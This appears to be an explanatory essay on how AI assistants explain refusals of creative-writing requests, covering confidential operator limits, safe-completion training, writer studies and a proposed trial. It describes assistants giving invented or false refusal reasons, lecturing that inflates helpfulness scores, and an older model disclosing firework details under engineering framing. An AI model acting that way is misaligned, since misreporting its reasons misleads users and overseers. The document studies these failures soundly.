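| A convention about adult erotica | "I can't write this scene explicitly. Here's a version that fades to black." | "The company's rule follows a common convention that accepts more violence than explicit sex. That's why I wrote the torture scene and not this one. You may well disagree with it." | After answering one objection |
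| An absolute ban on sexual content involving minors | "I can't write sexual content involving a minor. I can write about the aftermath instead." | "The rule has no exception for fiction. A sexual depiction of a child can itself be abusive material, but describing a murder doesn't kill anyone." | After giving that answer |
| A confidential limit set by the app's operator | "I can't write explicit scenes in this app, but I can fade to black." | "I can't go into the reason. Another service may be able to help." | Immediately, since there is nothing to add |

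For adult erotica, the answer in the table is long because it has to mention both the sex scene and the torture scene. Shorter answers are worse. If the model says "Explicit content can be harmful," the novelist can reasonably ask about the torture. "We have to draw the line somewhere" is true of every line, so it doesn't explain this one. "Some readers find explicit sex uncomfortable" is closer to the truth, but plenty of readers find torture uncomfortable too.

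The developer could put that answer in the first refusal, and the experiments on satisfaction somewhat support this. But many users only want a usable scene, and the comparison with violence may not have occurred to them. Naming the limit and supplying the milder scene are probably enough until a user asks why.

Suppose the novelist then objects that the convention is prudish and that readers of romantic thrillers expect explicit scenes. The assistant can reply, "That's a fair criticism, but I can't change the rule," and go back to the book. If it keeps debating, the novelist may reasonably think that a better argument would succeed. But if the novelist offers new information rather than another argument, such as that the published rule has an exception for artistic work, the assistant should check whether the exception applies.

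The ban on sexual content involving minors needs less discussion. Suppose the novelist, whose book includes a murdered child, now wants a sexual scene involving a fifteen-year-old. In OpenAI's example about a school pupil and a teacher, the assistant names the prohibited category and offers a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences instead. If the novelist asks why the murder was allowed, the assistant should give a real answer. That answer shouldn't be "it's illegal", because purely written material is legal in some countries. After that, the assistant shouldn't discuss how much detail might be acceptable, because it can't write any sexual version of the scene.

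The assistant can be firm without accusing the novelist. Li and colleagues found that 23% of refusals about sex-related crimes expressed sympathy or concern, sometimes in ways that implied the user was mentally ill. When a user asked for chatrooms that distribute child abuse material, Claude Opus 4.6 refused and suggested a helpline for people attracted to children. That reply may be sensible there, but a novelist writing about abuse would take it as an accusation.

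When a limit is confidential, the main danger is that the assistant will invent a reason for it. It would also be lying if it denied having instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model has confidential instructions never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. OpenAI rejects both "yes" and "no" and accepts "Sorry, I can't help with that." The assistant could answer the same way if the novelist asked whether the app's owner had banned explicit scenes.

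The words "in this app" may reveal slightly more than OpenAI would like, since OpenAI tells the model to avoid hinting at hidden instructions. They're worth including because otherwise the novelist may conclude that no assistant will write the scene. OpenAI also forbids the model to apply a developer's instructions quietly in a way that misleads the user, "unless the instructions are explicitly marked as confidential". That exception is worrying because an operator could read it as permission to pass off a tame scene as the assistant's best work. Admitting that a limit exists avoids misleading the novelist and reveals very little, since they can see that the explicit scene is missing.

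### Training a model to give these replies

A developer can't write every reply in advance, so it has to train the model to produce suitable ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models had learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, which made them sensitive to phrasing. Its o3 model, for example, supplied the technical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance when a user framed the request as an engineering problem, but refused without giving a reason when a user asked more bluntly.

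Safe-completion training evaluates the reply instead of the request, and it has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a sample request and OpenAI's written policy for that category, such as erotica. It chooses a full answer, a partial answer that stays within the policy, or a refusal with a brief rationale and alternatives. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model to reproduce the reasoning and the reply, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

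In the second stage, the model practises writing replies and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and safety means compliance with OpenAI's policy. The next table shows the formula applied to the novelist's request, using invented scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full explicit scene | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| A borderline scene | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
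| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A brief explanation and a scene that fades to black | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a helpful reply that clearly breaks the policy scores nothing, and a safe reply that doesn't help scores little. The model scores highest by giving as much of the scene as the policy allows.

A refusal can also earn points for helpfulness if it is "transparent" and "well-reasoned". But the scoring models are given only the request and the final reply, so their scores can't show whether the stated reason produced the refusal. A plausible false reason could score as high as a true one. A developer that trains its assistant this way still has to check separately whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

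To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared their replies to real requests about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the older-style version more helpful 30% of the time, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, against 87% of the older-style replies. Sexual content wasn't part of that comparison, but it was among the roughly 9,000 requests OpenAI graded automatically.

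In the automatic grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain may have come from lecturing. A hard refusal scores 1, while a reply that does nothing for the task but offers "safety education" or advice on well-being scores 2. An assistant that refused the love scene and added a paragraph about healthy relationships could therefore outscore one that simply refused. A good scene that fades to black should score 3, so useful help would still score higher than a lecture.

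OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better than its predecessor at safely completing unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. It also reports that the model applies limits for users under 18 more consistently. The overview doesn't cover whether the model's explanations are accurate.

Accurate explanations could become harder to give because OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two novelists might ask for the same bombing scene and get different answers because OpenAI has flagged one of them. If the assistant cited only the content of the scene, it would leave out part of the reason. OpenAI describes this feature as applying to information that could help or harm, so it probably doesn't affect love scenes.

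### How creative writers react to refusals

Most experiments on refusals recruit ordinary users and give them a task. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead studied 22 creative writers and based the requests on their usual work. But the requests were innocuous, such as one for the start of a story. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to refuse them because they wanted to know whether refusals could make writers think about how much they rely on AI.

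The refusals varied in several ways. The chatbot claimed that it lacked the ability, argued that asking an AI was inappropriate, or suggested three other activities. It either refused at once or first asked why the writer wanted help. Its tone was standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational or critical. No style suited every writer, because their reactions depended on the stage they had reached, their beliefs about writing, and the role they wanted the AI to play.

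While the researchers were planning the study, eight writers also tried a chatbot that refused requests. One said, "I need a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable," which supports giving the novelist a reason. But these writers had no content rule to dispute, and being refused an opening paragraph may well have seemed odder to them than being refused an explicit scene would have. Some of the reasons the chatbot gave were also untrue, since it could have written the openings.

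People react differently to refusals, which is a reason to keep the tone plain. In one of the humorous refusals, the chatbot compares the writer's request to asking "a toaster to DJ a wedding". Some novelists would laugh and others would feel mocked about a chapter they cared about, and the assistant usually can't tell which kind it is talking to.

Asking about the writer's motive first is also risky. If the rule has no exceptions based on motive, the novelist would explain the purpose of the chapter and be refused anyway. One of the eight writers, however, thought a question would make a refusal "gentler".

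### Four failures and how to spot them

A developer can look for four common failures in its assistant's replies.

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturing | The assistant criticises the user or states a general moral principle | Cut the principle and keep the limit |
| A reason that also condemns what the assistant just wrote | The sentence works equally well with "torture" in place of "sex" | Find a reason that separates the two, or only name the category |
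| A false reason | The refusal remains when the stated obstacle is gone, or users get conflicting reasons | Cite the written rule, or only name the category |
| A long reason repeated at every refusal | The same sentences recur throughout a conversation | Explain once, then keep later refusals short |

Reviewers can easily find lectures and repetition by reading transcripts. To find a reason that would also rule out content the assistant allowed, they have to check what it wrote earlier. For example, "this is too disturbing" seems reasonable unless the assistant has already written a torture scene. A false reason may be the most persuasive sentence in a transcript, and reviewers may not be able to tell from the transcript that it is false.

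Repetition matters because giving reasons raised satisfaction less in the groups that saw more refusals. The October 2025 Model Spec already instructs the model not to repeat information within a conversation and to apologise only once. But if the novelist starts a new conversation for each chapter, the assistant may have no record of having explained the rule.

### A trial of the four levels

Reviewing transcripts can't show how an explanation affects the people who read it, and Li and colleagues didn't test that either. A developer or a university could find out with a randomised trial comparing the four levels of explanation.

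The participants would be adults who write fiction and have agreed to work with violent and sexual material. Each would get the outline of a chapter containing a torture scene and an explicit love scene. They would earn a bonus for finishing the chapter, so that they have something to lose if the assistant refuses. The assistant would write the torture scene and refuse to write the explicit sex.

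The reasons should be true, unlike the scripted ones in earlier experiments. A university could build a small writing app whose ethics committee had approved violent scenes but not explicit sexual ones. The four groups, or arms, would then read the following:

| Arm | Refusal |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Category statement | "I can't write explicit sexual content." |
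| Rationale | "I can't write explicit sexual content, because this app's ethics committee hasn't approved it." |
| Contrastive explanation | "I can't write explicit sexual content, because this app's ethics committee approved violent scenes but not explicit ones." |

Participants in every arm would get the same offer of a scene that fades to black. The researchers could add a neutral sentence, such as "The app has saved your draft," to make the shorter refusals about as long as the others. Otherwise, a difference between the arms might come from length alone.

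The trial would measure three outcomes, in this order:

1. **Further attempts:** whether participants try again to get the explicit scene during the rest of the session. Asking why, or accepting the milder version, wouldn't count.
2. **Prediction:** how many of 12 new requests they correctly expect the assistant to grant or refuse. The researchers would get the right answers by running each request several times, and would choose six of each kind so that always guessing "refuse" scores only 50%.
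3. **Perceived arbitrariness:** how strongly they agree, from 1 to 7, that the assistant has no good reason for treating the two scenes differently.

The question about arbitrariness comes last because it points out the contrast to everyone, including people who hadn't noticed it.

The researchers also have to choose the smallest difference the study should be able to detect. The rationale and the contrastive explanation differ by only a few words, so the effect may be small. A reasonable target is 0.2 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the target would be a difference of 0.3 points.

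With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power), the number of people needed is:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With unrounded values the result is 392.4, so the trial needs 393 people per arm, or 1,572 in all. An effect of half a standard deviation would need only 63 per arm. A trial with 393 per arm could also detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of people who try again.

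That calculation covers one comparison between two arms, which the researchers should choose in advance. The best choice is probably to compare the rationale with the contrastive explanation, since nobody has done that. If they wanted to weight all three steps between successive levels equally, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would raise the requirement to 524 per arm, or 2,096 in all.

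This design gives an explanation to everyone, whereas the novelist asked for one. Researchers could instead give everyone the same first refusal and vary only the answer to "why?". That would be closer to the novelist's situation, but if one participant in four asked, the researchers would need 6,288 participants to get 1,572 who asked.

The three outcomes may conflict. If the contrastive explanation made the rule seem less arbitrary but didn't improve predictions, it would have reassured people without helping them plan their next chapter. If it improved predictions but made the rule seem more arbitrary, the developer might keep the explanation and reconsider the rule. If further attempts increased, the researchers would have to read the messages to tell evasion from misunderstanding.
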